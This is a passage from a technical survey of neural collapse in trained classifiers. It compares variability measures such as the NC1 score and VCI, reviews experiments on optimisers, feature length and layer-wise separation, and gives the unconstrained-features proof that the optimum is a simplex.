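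VCI and the NC1 score both come from the squared error of a classifier. The NC1 score is the error of M†, which would be optimal if the features had collapsed, while VCI comes from the best classifier for the actual features. In the example, the error summed over outputs is 0.0333 for M† and 0.0317 for the best classifier. Suppose $r_i$ is the noise-to-signal ratio in the i-th direction of the class-mean subspace, and the scatter varies independently along these directions and outside them. The NC1 score is then the sum of the $r_i$ divided by K, and VCI is the average of $r_i/(1+r_i)$. One direction with a weak signal can therefore make the NC1 score arbitrarily large, but it can raise VCI by at most one over the number of directions.

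In the two-dimensional counterexample from the section on computing the score, adding the second feature coordinate to the first doubled the NC1 score, although a linear classifier performed just as well. The same change raises the trace ratio from 2 to 3 but leaves VCI at 0.5. The total covariance changes from diag(2, 1) to a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), but VCI stays the same because Tr(Σ_T†Σ_B) is 1/2 in both cases.

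The flattened triangle shows how the measures treat two classes whose means approach each other while the within-class scatter stays fixed.

| Distance between the two class means | NC1 score | Trace ratio | CDNV | VCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | 0.033 | 0.175 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 0.11 | 16.7 | 0.35 | 19.5 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.35 | infinite | 0.52 |

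The trace ratio hardly changes after the first step, and CDNV grows without limit. VCI levels off near one half because the features lose one of their two useful directions. The last VCI value depends on setting the rank of Σ_B to min(K−1, d), as Xu and Liu do. When the two means coincide, the true rank drops to 1, and dividing by it would return VCI to 0.048.

VCI also has a simple baseline for uninformative labels. If the features vary in all d directions, K−1 is at most d, and the sample contains more than d examples, the expected VCI over random shuffles of the labels is 1 − d/(Kn−1). This formula holds for any covariance, unlike the corresponding one for the NC1 score. With ten classes, 512 dimensions and 5,000 examples per class, the baseline is 0.99. With only five examples per class, VCI is 0 for any labelling, so it is also misleading for small samples.

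### What Xu and Liu found in trained networks

In Xu and Liu's three ResNet18 runs on CIFAR-10, VCI fell along with the NC1 score, while the within-class cosine distance and the trace ratio showed no consistent trend. The runs used different learning-rate schedules, and one also omitted weight decay, but all three reached at least 92.1% test accuracy.

Xu and Liu then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs, once with cross-entropy and twice with squared error. All four measures fell, and the squared-error networks collapsed further than the cross-entropy network. VCI fell on test images as well as training images, which they took as a sign that collapse reflects the underlying data and not only overfitting.

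The disagreement on CIFAR-10 fits the pattern in their ResNet-50, where scatter fell inside the class-mean subspace and rose outside it. The trace ratio combines these opposing trends, so whether it rises or falls depends on which is larger.

Xu and Liu concluded that a measure whose minimum requires full collapse is too strict for practical use. That conclusion holds for predicting how well a linear classifier performs, but not for testing whether Σ_W tends to zero, because VCI, like the NC1 score, leaves out the outside scatter, which grew. That scatter also affects methods that use plain distances, such as nearest-neighbour classification.

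VCI inverts Σ_T rather than Σ_B, so it also avoids the inflation that tiny eigenvalues of Σ_B produce, such as the 999th eigenvalue of about 0.002 in the ResNet-50. The eigenvalues of Σ_T were larger and more even because they include the within-class variance.

The last experiment tested whether the measures predict transfer, which is how well a linear probe on the pretrained features classifies other datasets. Xu and Liu pretrained two groups of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In the first group they varied the temperature τ, which divides the scores before the network converts them to probabilities. In the second they added a penalty, with weight λ, that discourages features of the same class from pointing in the same direction. They fitted probes on ten datasets, including photographs of pets, flowers, cars and aircraft. Their transfer score is the average log odds of a correct answer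 on these datasets minus the log odds on ImageNet. The table gives five of the eleven settings.

| Setting | NC1 score | Trace ratio | Within-class cosine similarity | VCI | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 0.46 | 0.796 | 0.33 |
| τ = 1.0 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.720 | 0.12 |
| λ = 2.5 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.41 | 0.722 | 0.04 |
| λ = 5 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.710 | −0.05 |
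| λ = 10 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 0.17 | 0.665 | −0.24 |

When the temperature varied, more spread went with better transfer on every measure. When the penalty varied, more spread went with worse transfer on the trace ratio and the cosine measure, and tended to on the NC1 score. Only VCI had the same relationship with transfer in both groups. The penalty probably pushed features apart in directions that a linear classifier can discount. The trace ratio includes all of this scatter, while VCI fell because the classes had become easier to separate linearly.

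The evidence for VCI is more limited than its consistent sign suggests. Across the five penalty runs, the trace ratio's correlation with transfer is −1.00, a nearly perfect reversal, but the NC1 score's is only −0.41. In the temperature group, about two thirds of the change in the transfer score came from rising ImageNet accuracy, which the score subtracts, rather than from falling accuracy on the other datasets. Similar VCI values can also correspond to different transfer scores in the two groups. The run with τ = 1.0 and the run with λ = 3.75 had VCIs of 0.720 and 0.719, but transfer scores of 0.12 and −0.01.

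Xu and Liu define NC1 without the factor 1/K, but a VCI of 0.72 over 999 directions implies a trace of at least 2,500. The NC1 values in the table must therefore include the factor, unless a cutoff removed most of the directions.

### What each measure ignores

| Measure | What it ignores | Changes to the features that leave it the same | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 score | Scatter outside the class-mean subspace | Shifts; invertible linear maps that act separately inside and outside that subspace | Pseudo-inverse of Σ_B (d × d) or M (d × K) |
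| Trace ratio | Direction of the scatter; uneven spacing of class means | Shifts, rotations, one common rescaling | Two passes over the data |
| CDNV | Direction of the scatter | Shifts, rotations, one common rescaling | Two passes, plus one distance per pair of classes |
| Cosine class separation | Lengths of the features | Rotations; rescaling each feature separately | One pass over the data |
| Numerical rank | Overall size of each class's features | Rotations; rescaling each class separately | Largest singular value for each class |
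| Within-class effective rank | Size of the scatter | Shifts, rotations; rescaling each class separately | All singular values of K covariance matrices |
| VCI | Scatter that a linear classifier can avoid or cancel | Shifts; every invertible linear map | Pseudo-inverse of Σ_T (d × d) |

The computation needed for CDNV grows in proportion to d, so *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* recommends it as a substitute for the NC1 score when d is large. Comparing class pairs adds little computation, even with a thousand classes (499,500 pairs). The computation needed to invert a d × d matrix grows roughly with the cube of d. VCI can't avoid this inversion by using the smaller matrix M, because Σ_T includes the scatter of individual examples.

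### A within-class variability that rises

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto reported in November 2026 that another kind of within-class variability grows while the NC1 score falls. They used the networks and the four image datasets from the previous section and looked at correlations between hidden units instead of distances between features.

For each class they built a graph called a connectome, a term borrowed from brain imaging, whose nodes are the 4,096 units of a hidden layer. The weight of the edge between two units is the absolute Pearson correlation of their activations across the class's training examples, which is 1 when the relation between them is exactly linear and 0 when they have no linear relation. Removing the edges from weakest to strongest splits the graph into more and more pieces, and the weights at which it splits form a list of 4,095 numbers. The distance between two connectomes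 is the mean squared difference between their sorted lists. This technique comes from persistent homology, a branch of topology that tracks how the pieces and loops of a shape change as a threshold varies.

A connectome is computed from a group of examples, so the distance from a single example to a connectome is undefined. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto therefore split each class at random into two halves, built a connectome from each half, and measured the class's variability as the distance between the two connectomes. They also divided this variability by the distance between the connectomes of different classes. The table shows both quantities for the last hidden layer, before training and in the terminal phase.

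| Dataset | Split-half variability (× 10⁻⁴) | Relative to the distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 → 59 | 0.01 → 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.7 → 169 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 → 59 | 0.03 → 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.7 → 68 | 0.11 → 0.28 |

Over the same period the NC1 score fell by two to three orders of magnitude on the first three datasets and by more on CIFAR-100. Across networks and checkpoints, the rank correlation between the NC1 score and relative connectome variability was about −0.9 on the first three datasets but only −0.21 on CIFAR-100. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto describe the rise as the opposite of the behaviour expected from NC1.

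The two findings do not conflict, because correlation does not depend on the size of the scatter. If training shrinks every feature's deviation from its class mean by a factor of a thousand and leaves the class means in place, the NC1 score falls a millionfold, but the correlations and the split-half variability stay the same. The NC1 score measures how large the remaining scatter is relative to the class means, while the connectome measure shows whether the pattern of that scatter is the same in two halves of a class. If Σ_W = 0, no unit varies within a class and the correlations are undefined.

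A rise in the connectome measure therefore means that the small remaining scatter has become less consistent. Inactive units are one possible cause. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto call a unit dead for a class if it outputs zero for every example of that class, and they set the undefined correlations of such units to zero. When they repeated the analysis using only units that were dead for fewer than 20% of the classes, variability still rose 47-fold to 217-fold on the three smaller datasets. The CIFAR-100 result is less reliable because only 161 of the 4,096 units remained.

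This correction may not remove the whole effect. A unit that fires for only three examples of a class is not dead, but its correlations depend almost entirely on which half those examples fall into. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto propose experiments with activation functions that never output exact zeros, which would help to test this explanation. They used only one random split per network, and all their networks used ReLU and squared error, so it is not yet known whether the rise accompanies neural collapse in general.

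## What trained image classifiers show

Most of the evidence for neural collapse comes from image classifiers. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* reported the first experiments, which used one loss and one optimiser. Later studies varied both, tracked the size of the features during training, and looked for collapse in earlier layers.

### The 2020 experiments

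Papyan, Han and Donoho used seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They subsampled three of these datasets to give every class the same number of images. On each dataset they trained networks from three families. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output, and DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block. Papyan, Han and Donoho chose each network's depth by trial and error to suit the difficulty of the dataset, so the ResNets ranged from 18 layers on MNIST to 152 on ImageNet.

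Papyan, Han and Donoho trained all the networks to minimise cross-entropy, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and weight decay. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, cutting the learning rate tenfold twice during training. They tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the others, training 480 networks in total. For each combination of dataset and family, they reported the network with the best test accuracy in the last epoch, giving 21 networks in all.

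Some of these datasets contain mislabelled images, which can prevent a network from reaching zero training error. The study therefore counted the terminal phase from the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

Every measure of collapse fell during training. The class means became more equal in length, as did the classifier's weight vectors. For both the means and the weights, the cosines between pairs of classes became more equal and approached −1/(K−1). The distance between the rescaled classifier and the rescaled class means shrank, and the classifier disagreed with the nearest-mean rule on fewer and fewer test images. The NC1 score kept falling well after the terminal phase began.

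The plots show a trend toward neural collapse more than full collapse. The final NC1 score was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet, where the scatter within classes was still as large as the differences between classes. All the published curves come from one training recipe.

### What the terminal phase did to test accuracy

The study also compared each network's test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase with its accuracy in the last epoch. The table gives the change in percentage points.

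| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

The median change in test accuracy was +0.35 percentage points, and the mean was +0.50. VGG improved on every dataset, but three of the other fourteen networks got worse. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, which is five of the 10,000 test images.

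Choosing the learning rate by the best test accuracy in the last epoch favours runs that happened to finish well, so the table probably overstates the benefit of continued training. The drops in learning rate can also raise accuracy by themselves, and the table gives no way to separate their effect from that of collapse.

Papyan, Han and Donoho also measured robustness. For 100 test images per network, they computed the smallest change that would alter the predicted class, relative to the size of the image. This minimum change grew during the terminal phase by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain.

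### Six optimisers and the NC0 score

Zhao and colleagues tested whether collapse depends on the optimiser. They trained two small networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and Signum, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction set by the gradient. They ran each optimiser with coupled and decoupled weight decay, and call the decoupled versions SGDW, AdamW and SignumW. Varying the learning rate, momentum and weight decay gave 3,888 runs of 200 epochs, and they added some smaller experiments. They analysed the runs that reached 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 in all.

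The NC0 score measures the length of the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, $s = W^\top\mathbf{1}$, which must be zero if NC2 and NC3 both hold. The paper's theorems use the squared length of $s$ divided by K, and its experiments use the length divided by d.

NC0 is easier to analyse than the other scores because cross-entropy alone never changes s under gradient descent. One example with feature h contributes $(p_k - y_k)h$ to the gradient for $w_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives class k and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the $y_k$, so the contributions add up to zero over the classes. Only weight decay can move s, and plain SGD with learning rate η and weight decay λ shrinks it by the same proportion at each step:

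$$s_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,s_t$$

Coupled weight decay passes through the momentum average, which speeds up the shrinkage by a factor of about 1/(1−β) for momentum β, or tenfold at the usual β = 0.9. Decoupled weight decay bypasses momentum, so it does not have this speedup. A run on 60,000 images in batches of 128 takes 469 steps per epoch. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that starts at 0.0679 and drops tenfold after each third of the 200 epochs, the formula predicts that s loses 69% of its length under SGDW, which matches the fall that Zhao and colleagues measured.

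Adaptive optimisers break the cancellation. Zhao and colleagues proved this for SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, with the features held fixed at the vertices of a simplex. For the K weights attached to one feature coordinate, the gradient has one large entry and K−1 small entries of the opposite sign, which add up to zero. After SignGD replaces them with −1 and +1, they add up to K−2. Each step therefore pushes s further from zero, and decoupled weight decay pulls it back in proportion to its length. The two balance at an NC0 of

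$$\frac{(K-2)^2}{\lambda^2}$$

which is positive whenever there are more than two classes. With coupled weight decay, the penalty joins the gradient before the optimiser takes the sign. Once the weights are large enough, the penalty outweighs the loss and flips some of the signs, so NC0 rises and then falls. Zhao and colleagues proved that some schedule of decreasing learning rates brings it to zero. (The summary table in their paper lists the two SignGD results the wrong way round.)

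The table shows final scores for ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST with the 2020 recipe. The percentages compare the NC1 score with its value in the untrained network.

| Optimiser | NC0 | NC1 score | Fall in NC1 score | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 96.3% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 99.5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 97.2% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
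| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 98.1% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 95.7% | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Each optimiser did better with coupled weight decay. For SGD, the gap arises mostly because decoupled decay is about ten times weaker at the same setting. When Zhao and colleagues selected the run with the best NC3 score for each optimiser, SGDW reached an NC1 score of 0.01 and an NC3 score of 0.10, slightly better than SGD. Stronger decay did not close the gap for AdamW, whose best run used a weight decay of 5 and still ended with an NC0 of 8.09.

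They also blended Adam and AdamW on MNIST, keeping total weight decay fixed and shifting it gradually from decoupled to coupled. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly as the coupled share grew, while validation accuracy barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimisers need coupled weight decay for neural collapse. Their evidence is strong for NC3 but weaker for variability collapse (NC1), since AdamW's best run had as low an NC1 score as any other optimiser's. Their NC3 score also includes any vector shared by all the rows of W, which does not affect predictions, so some of AdamW's misalignment may not affect the loss.

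### Scores that level off above zero

During training, the scores typically fall quickly and then flatten at a small positive value. It is hard to tell from the curve whether they would reach zero with longer training.

A large percentage fall in NC1 does not by itself show that features have collapsed. AdamW's NC1 score of 0.20 is 97% below its starting value of about 7, but the classes overlapped heavily at the start, and learning to classify at all requires most of that fall. If the class means form a simplex and the noise is even, a score of 0.20 puts the midpoint between two class means 4.7 standard deviations from either one, which is enough for near-perfect accuracy. Within each class, the features' standard deviation in each direction is still almost half that of the class means, so the classes form well-separated clouds rather than points. Adam's score on the same task is five times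 lower, so the task did not prevent further collapse.

The learning-rate schedule can also flatten a curve. In the 200-epoch recipe, the rate drops to a hundredth of its initial value for the last third of training. By the formula for s, about 90% of the total weight decay acts during the first third, so a score that depends on weight decay will then stop changing, whatever value it has reached.

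When Zhao and colleagues extended some Fashion-MNIST runs to 2,000 epochs, the NC1 and NC2 scores of networks trained with AdamW improved for some values of weight decay, but NC0 and NC3 hardly changed. NC0 can also serve as a check, because it can rise while the other scores settle at values that look like collapse.

Researchers disagree about which NC3 scores indicate collapse. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Harun and colleagues that reported collapse under AdamW with NC3 scores of around 0.5, but they consider scores of that size a sign that collapse has not occurred.

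Two of their SGD runs, with momentum 0.7 and 0.9 and the same weight decay, reached almost exactly the same training loss but clearly different collapse scores. Networks with the same loss may therefore have quite different geometry, even after the loss has stopped falling.

### The length of features at collapse

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* examines what marks the onset of collapse. It uses the trace ratio, so its values are not comparable with the NC1 scores above. The study switched the loss from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 epochs, because cross-entropy alone had not produced collapse in this set-up. In a test of cross-entropy alone, a fully connected network with five hidden layers reached 99% training accuracy on MNIST within 20 epochs, but its trace ratio never fell below 0.076 over 600 epochs. The test used Adam and only one random start, so it does not show that cross-entropy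 fails in general.

The study recorded the average length of the feature vectors at the first epoch when the trace ratio dropped below a cutoff. In the MNIST network, this length fell from about 27 early in training to about 1 at that epoch. For a given network design and dataset, the length at collapse varied little between runs.

| Dataset | Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
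| MNIST | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

As weight decay varied from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the epoch of collapse ranged from 290 to 380, but the length stayed within about 6% of its average. The study calls this length a threshold specific to each pair of network and dataset.

To test whether reaching the threshold causes collapse, the study took MNIST networks at the end of the cross-entropy phase, when the average feature length was about 16, and multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or by 3. This changed the average feature length to 4.9 or 48.7. Training then continued on squared error, with three random starts for each condition and for an unaltered control.

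| Change to the weights | Feature length after the change | Epoch of collapse | Feature length at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 287 | 1.10 |
| Multiplied by 0.3 | 4.9 | 317 | 1.09 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 48.7 | 317 | 1.05 |

All nine networks collapsed at nearly the same feature length, and the differences in timing were not statistically significant. The features that started shorter overshot, shrinking to just below 1 before growing back. Shrinking the features did not bring collapse forward, as it should have if short features triggered it. The study concludes that training draws the features towards a characteristic length while it collapses them, and that neither process drives the other. Feature length was also no better an early warning of collapse than the training loss or the gradient size.

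Squared error makes a characteristic length plausible, because its targets are fixed at 1 and 0. Suppose the class means and weight vectors lie on the same simplex, all with length r. The score for the correct class is r² and every other score is −r²/(K−1). With weight decay λ on both, the best length is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)}$$

or 0.95 for ten classes. That is close to the 1.05 measured on MNIST and almost independent of λ. It does not explain ResNet-20's 5.87. One possible reason is that the loss fixes the product of the two lengths much more firmly than the length of either, so a network that produces long features cheaply can pair them with short weight vectors.

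The threshold has limits. The fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 did not reach the cutoff of 0.01 within the planned training, so the study used 0.05 for them. Networks with SiLU activations levelled off near 0.05 without reliably crossing it, and ResNet-20 never collapsed properly on CIFAR-100. A weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ prevented the MNIST network from collapsing, and its trace ratio stayed near 0.03, although Zhao and colleagues' best Adam run used a weight decay a hundred times stronger. The two studies differ in network, loss and measure, so how much weight decay is too much probably depends on the set-up.

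### Collapse from layer to layer

All the results so far concern the last layer of features. He and Su asked how the earlier layers contribute, and computed their separation fuzziness, Tr(Σ_WΣ_B†), after every layer. In fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, they found that each layer multiplied the fuzziness by roughly the same factor ρ:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

where $D_0$ is the fuzziness of the raw images and $D_l$ its value after l layers. On a logarithmic scale the points lie on a straight line. Across networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, each trained with three optimisers, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of the fuzziness was between −0.997 and −1.

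In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell by a factor of 45 over the 19 layers before the classifier.

The pattern develops during training. In an untrained network, the fuzziness can rise with depth. Early in training, layers near the input improve fastest, and later layers then catch up. In the 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear around epoch 100, and He and Su report that it emerges before neural collapse.

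Adding layers can move ρ closer to 1, so deeper networks do not always separate classes better. The 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. Final fuzziness was lowest at a depth of 6 layers on MNIST, 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

He and Su explain why equal steps might be useful. The total reduction is the product of the ratios $D_{l+1}/D_l$. If a disturbance to the weights changes every ratio by the same small amount, the product changes least when all the ratios are equal. They concede that real disturbances are unlikely to be so uniform.

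The law did not hold in the language model BERT or in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of each batch. In ResNets and DenseNets it held from block to block but not from layer to layer.

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, later found that the even spacing depends on the network's nonlinearity and the noise in training. They plotted the logarithm of the trace ratio against depth for networks trained on MNIST, varying the activation function from linear to a full ReLU and the noise through the learning rate, batch size, dropout and corrupted data. With a strong nonlinearity and little noise, the last layers contributed most to separating the classes. Adding noise evened out the contributions, and with still more noise the early layers contributed most. He and Su's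 straight line is therefore the intermediate case, in which the layers contribute equally.

Shi and colleagues explain this by analogy with a chain of blocks joined by springs, fixed at one end and pulled at the other. Each spring represents a layer, and its stretch represents the separation that layer adds. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. Friction, which represents the nonlinearity, absorbs part of the pull at each block, so each spring stretches more than the one before it by μ/k, where μ is the friction and k the stiffness. Shaking the chain, which represents training noise, loosens the blocks and evens out the stretch. To reproduce networks whose early layers add the most separation, the model needs more friction for backward movement than for forward movement. The analogy matches the observed patterns well, but nobody has derived it from the equations of a network.

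On MNIST, test accuracy was highest when the curves were straight lines. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also became more accurate when extra dropout straightened its curve. These are correlations across training settings, and noise can improve accuracy in other ways.

### How a layer reduces within-class scatter

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, tried to find out which of the two steps reduces the scatter. Their explanation centres on the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

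$$G = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i} J_{k,i}J_{k,i}^\top$$

where $J_{k,i}$ holds the derivatives of the K outputs with respect to the layer's input for one example. G is large in the directions where a small change in the input would alter the outputs most. Multiplying the data by its square root stretches those directions and shrinks the ones that do not matter to the outputs.

A linear predictor shows why this causes collapse. Suppose f(x) = Bx fits every label exactly, giving 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its derivatives are the same everywhere, so G = BᵀB. After multiplication by $G^{1/2}$, the inner product between two examples x and x′ is

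$$x^\top G x' = (Bx)^\top(Bx')$$

which is 1 if they share a class and 0 if they do not. All the examples of a class now coincide, after a single step.

To test the idea without ordinary training, Beaglehole and colleagues used a method called Deep RFM. At each layer, it fits a kernel regression, which predicts labels from similarities between examples, and computes G for that predictor. It then multiplies the data by $G^{1/2}$ and applies a random, untrained nonlinear layer. After 18 such layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, centred examples of the same class had a cosine of about 1 and examples of different classes about −1/(K−1), as in a simplex. All the reduction in scatter came from the multiplication by $G^{1/2}$, and the random layers increased the scatter. Beaglehole and colleagues also proved that the distance from full collapse shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, up to a small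 error, when the data have at least as many dimensions as examples and the regression is close enough to linear.

They then examined networks trained by SGD. Any weight matrix factors into W = USVᵀ, where Vᵀ picks out directions in the input, S stretches or shrinks them, and U rotates the result. The rotation cannot change the trace ratio, so any reduction must come from SVᵀ or from the nonlinearity. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, most of the reduction came from SVᵀ. The matrix WᵀW, which SVᵀ determines, had an average correlation of 0.74 with G in both networks, compared with at most about 0.04 for unrelated directions. This supports the explanation, though the match is not exact.

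This result seems to conflict with He and Su, who argue that the nonlinearity is crucial because linear maps leave the fuzziness roughly unchanged, but the two studies use different measures. In the three-class example from earlier sections, a linear layer that deletes the third axis cuts the trace ratio from 0.175 to 0.05 because it removes scatter outside the class-mean subspace. The NC1 score stays at 0.033 because it never included that scatter. A linear step can therefore account for most of the reduction in one measure and almost none in the other. The choice of measure also helps explain why linear networks can follow an equal-separation law for the trace ratio, as Shi and colleagues note.

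Beaglehole and colleagues trained their networks from small initial weights, the setting in which WᵀW and G agree most closely. Within-class scatter shrank through the layers, but the class means moved strongly towards a simplex only in the last layer.

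## Why training favours collapse

A classifier can reach zero training error without gathering each class at a point or spacing its class means evenly, so the regularity of trained networks needs explaining. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* offered an explanation from information theory. Suppose a designer places K class means inside a ball of fixed radius, with Gaussian noise scattering the features around them, and wants the fewest misclassifications as the noise shrinks to zero. The error rate then falls exponentially, at a speed that depends on the distance between the closest pair of means, and only the simplex maximises that speed. This shows why a simplex is a good design, but the argument assumes vanishing noise (NC1) and does not involve training, whereas later theory starts from the loss.

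### The unconstrained features model

A network's features depend on its weights through many nonlinear layers, which makes the loss hard to analyse. The unconstrained features model drops those layers and treats the features of each training example as free variables, optimised together with W and b to minimise the loss. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training images.

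Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) named the unconstrained features model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, and Fang and colleagues (2021) called a closely related model the layer-peeled model. Kothapalli notes that others, including Lu and Steinerberger, had worked with the same idea without naming it.

The version closest to ordinary training comes from Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*. Let H be the d × Kn matrix whose columns are all the features. The objective is

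$$f(W,H,b) = L_{CE} + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

No finite features and weights minimise cross-entropy alone, so the analysis must limit their lengths. Fang and colleagues capped the total size of the weights W and features H, and Lu and Steinerberger fixed every vector at length 1. Zhu and colleagues used penalties because practitioners use them.

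Practitioners, though, penalise the weights of the earlier layers, not the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that the difference is small because, for bounded inputs, the sizes of the weight matrices limit the length of the features. They trained ResNet18 both ways and saw similar collapse. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.42% with ordinary weight decay and 77.92% with the penalty on features.

The feature penalty by itself explains variability collapse. Hold W and b fixed and replace every feature of a class by the class mean. Cross-entropy is convex in the features, so the average loss cannot rise. The penalty falls by

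$$\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\,Kn\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)$$

so any scatter at all is wasteful, in every direction. The same argument works for squared error and any other convex loss.

### Why the best solution is a simplex

A short proof gives the rest of the geometry by combining inequalities that Lu and Steinerberger used for unit-length vectors with the penalties of Zhu and colleagues. The proof requires equal class sizes and enough dimensions for a simplex.

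**Bound the loss by the average margin.** For an example of class k with scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, let the margin g be $s_k$ minus the average of the other K−1 scores. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applied to the exponential, it gives

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{s_j-s_k}\Big) \;\ge\; \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-g}\big)$$

The right-hand side is convex in $g$, so applying Jensen's inequality again, this time over the examples, shows that $L_{CE}$ is at least $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-\bar g})$, where $\bar g$ is the average margin.

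**Bound the margin by the norms.** When we average over classes of equal size, the biases cancel. With $\bar w$ for the average weight vector, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{k,i}\langle w_k-\bar w,\,h_{k,i}\rangle \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|\,\|H\|}{(K-1)\sqrt n}$$

**Add the penalties.** The two penalties on W and H together are at least $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,\|W\|\,\|H\|$. If q stands for the right-hand side of the previous bound, then

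$$f \;\ge\; \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-q}\big) + (K-1)\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}\;q$$

The right-hand side depends on a single number, q, and has a minimum that we can compute. A solution that reaches this minimum must turn every inequality into an equality, and those conditions spell out the geometry:

- Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires every feature of class k to be the same positive multiple of $w_k - \bar w$. The multiple does not depend on i, so all the features of a class coincide (NC1).
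- The bound also replaced the norm of the centred weight matrix, whose rows are $w_k - \bar w$, with $\|W\|$, which is larger unless $\bar w = 0$. The weight vectors therefore sum to zero, and each points along its class's centred mean (NC3).
- Equality in Jensen's inequality requires every wrong class to get the same score. With the bias at zero, $\langle w_j, w_k\rangle$ is then the same for all pairs. Vectors that sum to zero and have equal inner products also have equal lengths, and their cosines are −1/(K−1) (NC2).

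NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3. If the objective does not penalise the bias, the bias can take any value that all classes share.

The best margin is $\log\big(1/\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H} - K + 1\big)$. With ten classes of 5,000 examples each, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001, this is 3.58, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.80. Weaker penalties allow longer vectors and a lower loss but leave the shape unchanged. If $K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ is 1 or more, the penalties outweigh any reduction in classification loss, and the best solution sets every weight and feature to zero. In the model, weight decay controls the size of the simplex, and no best solution exists without it.

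### No bad local minima

Because f is not convex in W and H together, knowing its global minimum does not show that training can find it. Zhu and colleagues proved that when d is larger than K, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum, and therefore a simplex, or a strict saddle, where f decreases along some direction of negative curvature.

The simplest example is the all-zero solution, where every class gets probability 1/K and the gradient is zero. If W and H both move a small distance ε towards a matching simplex, the margin and the penalties both grow in proportion to ε². As long as $K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ is below 1, the loss falls faster than the penalties rise, so the point is a saddle.

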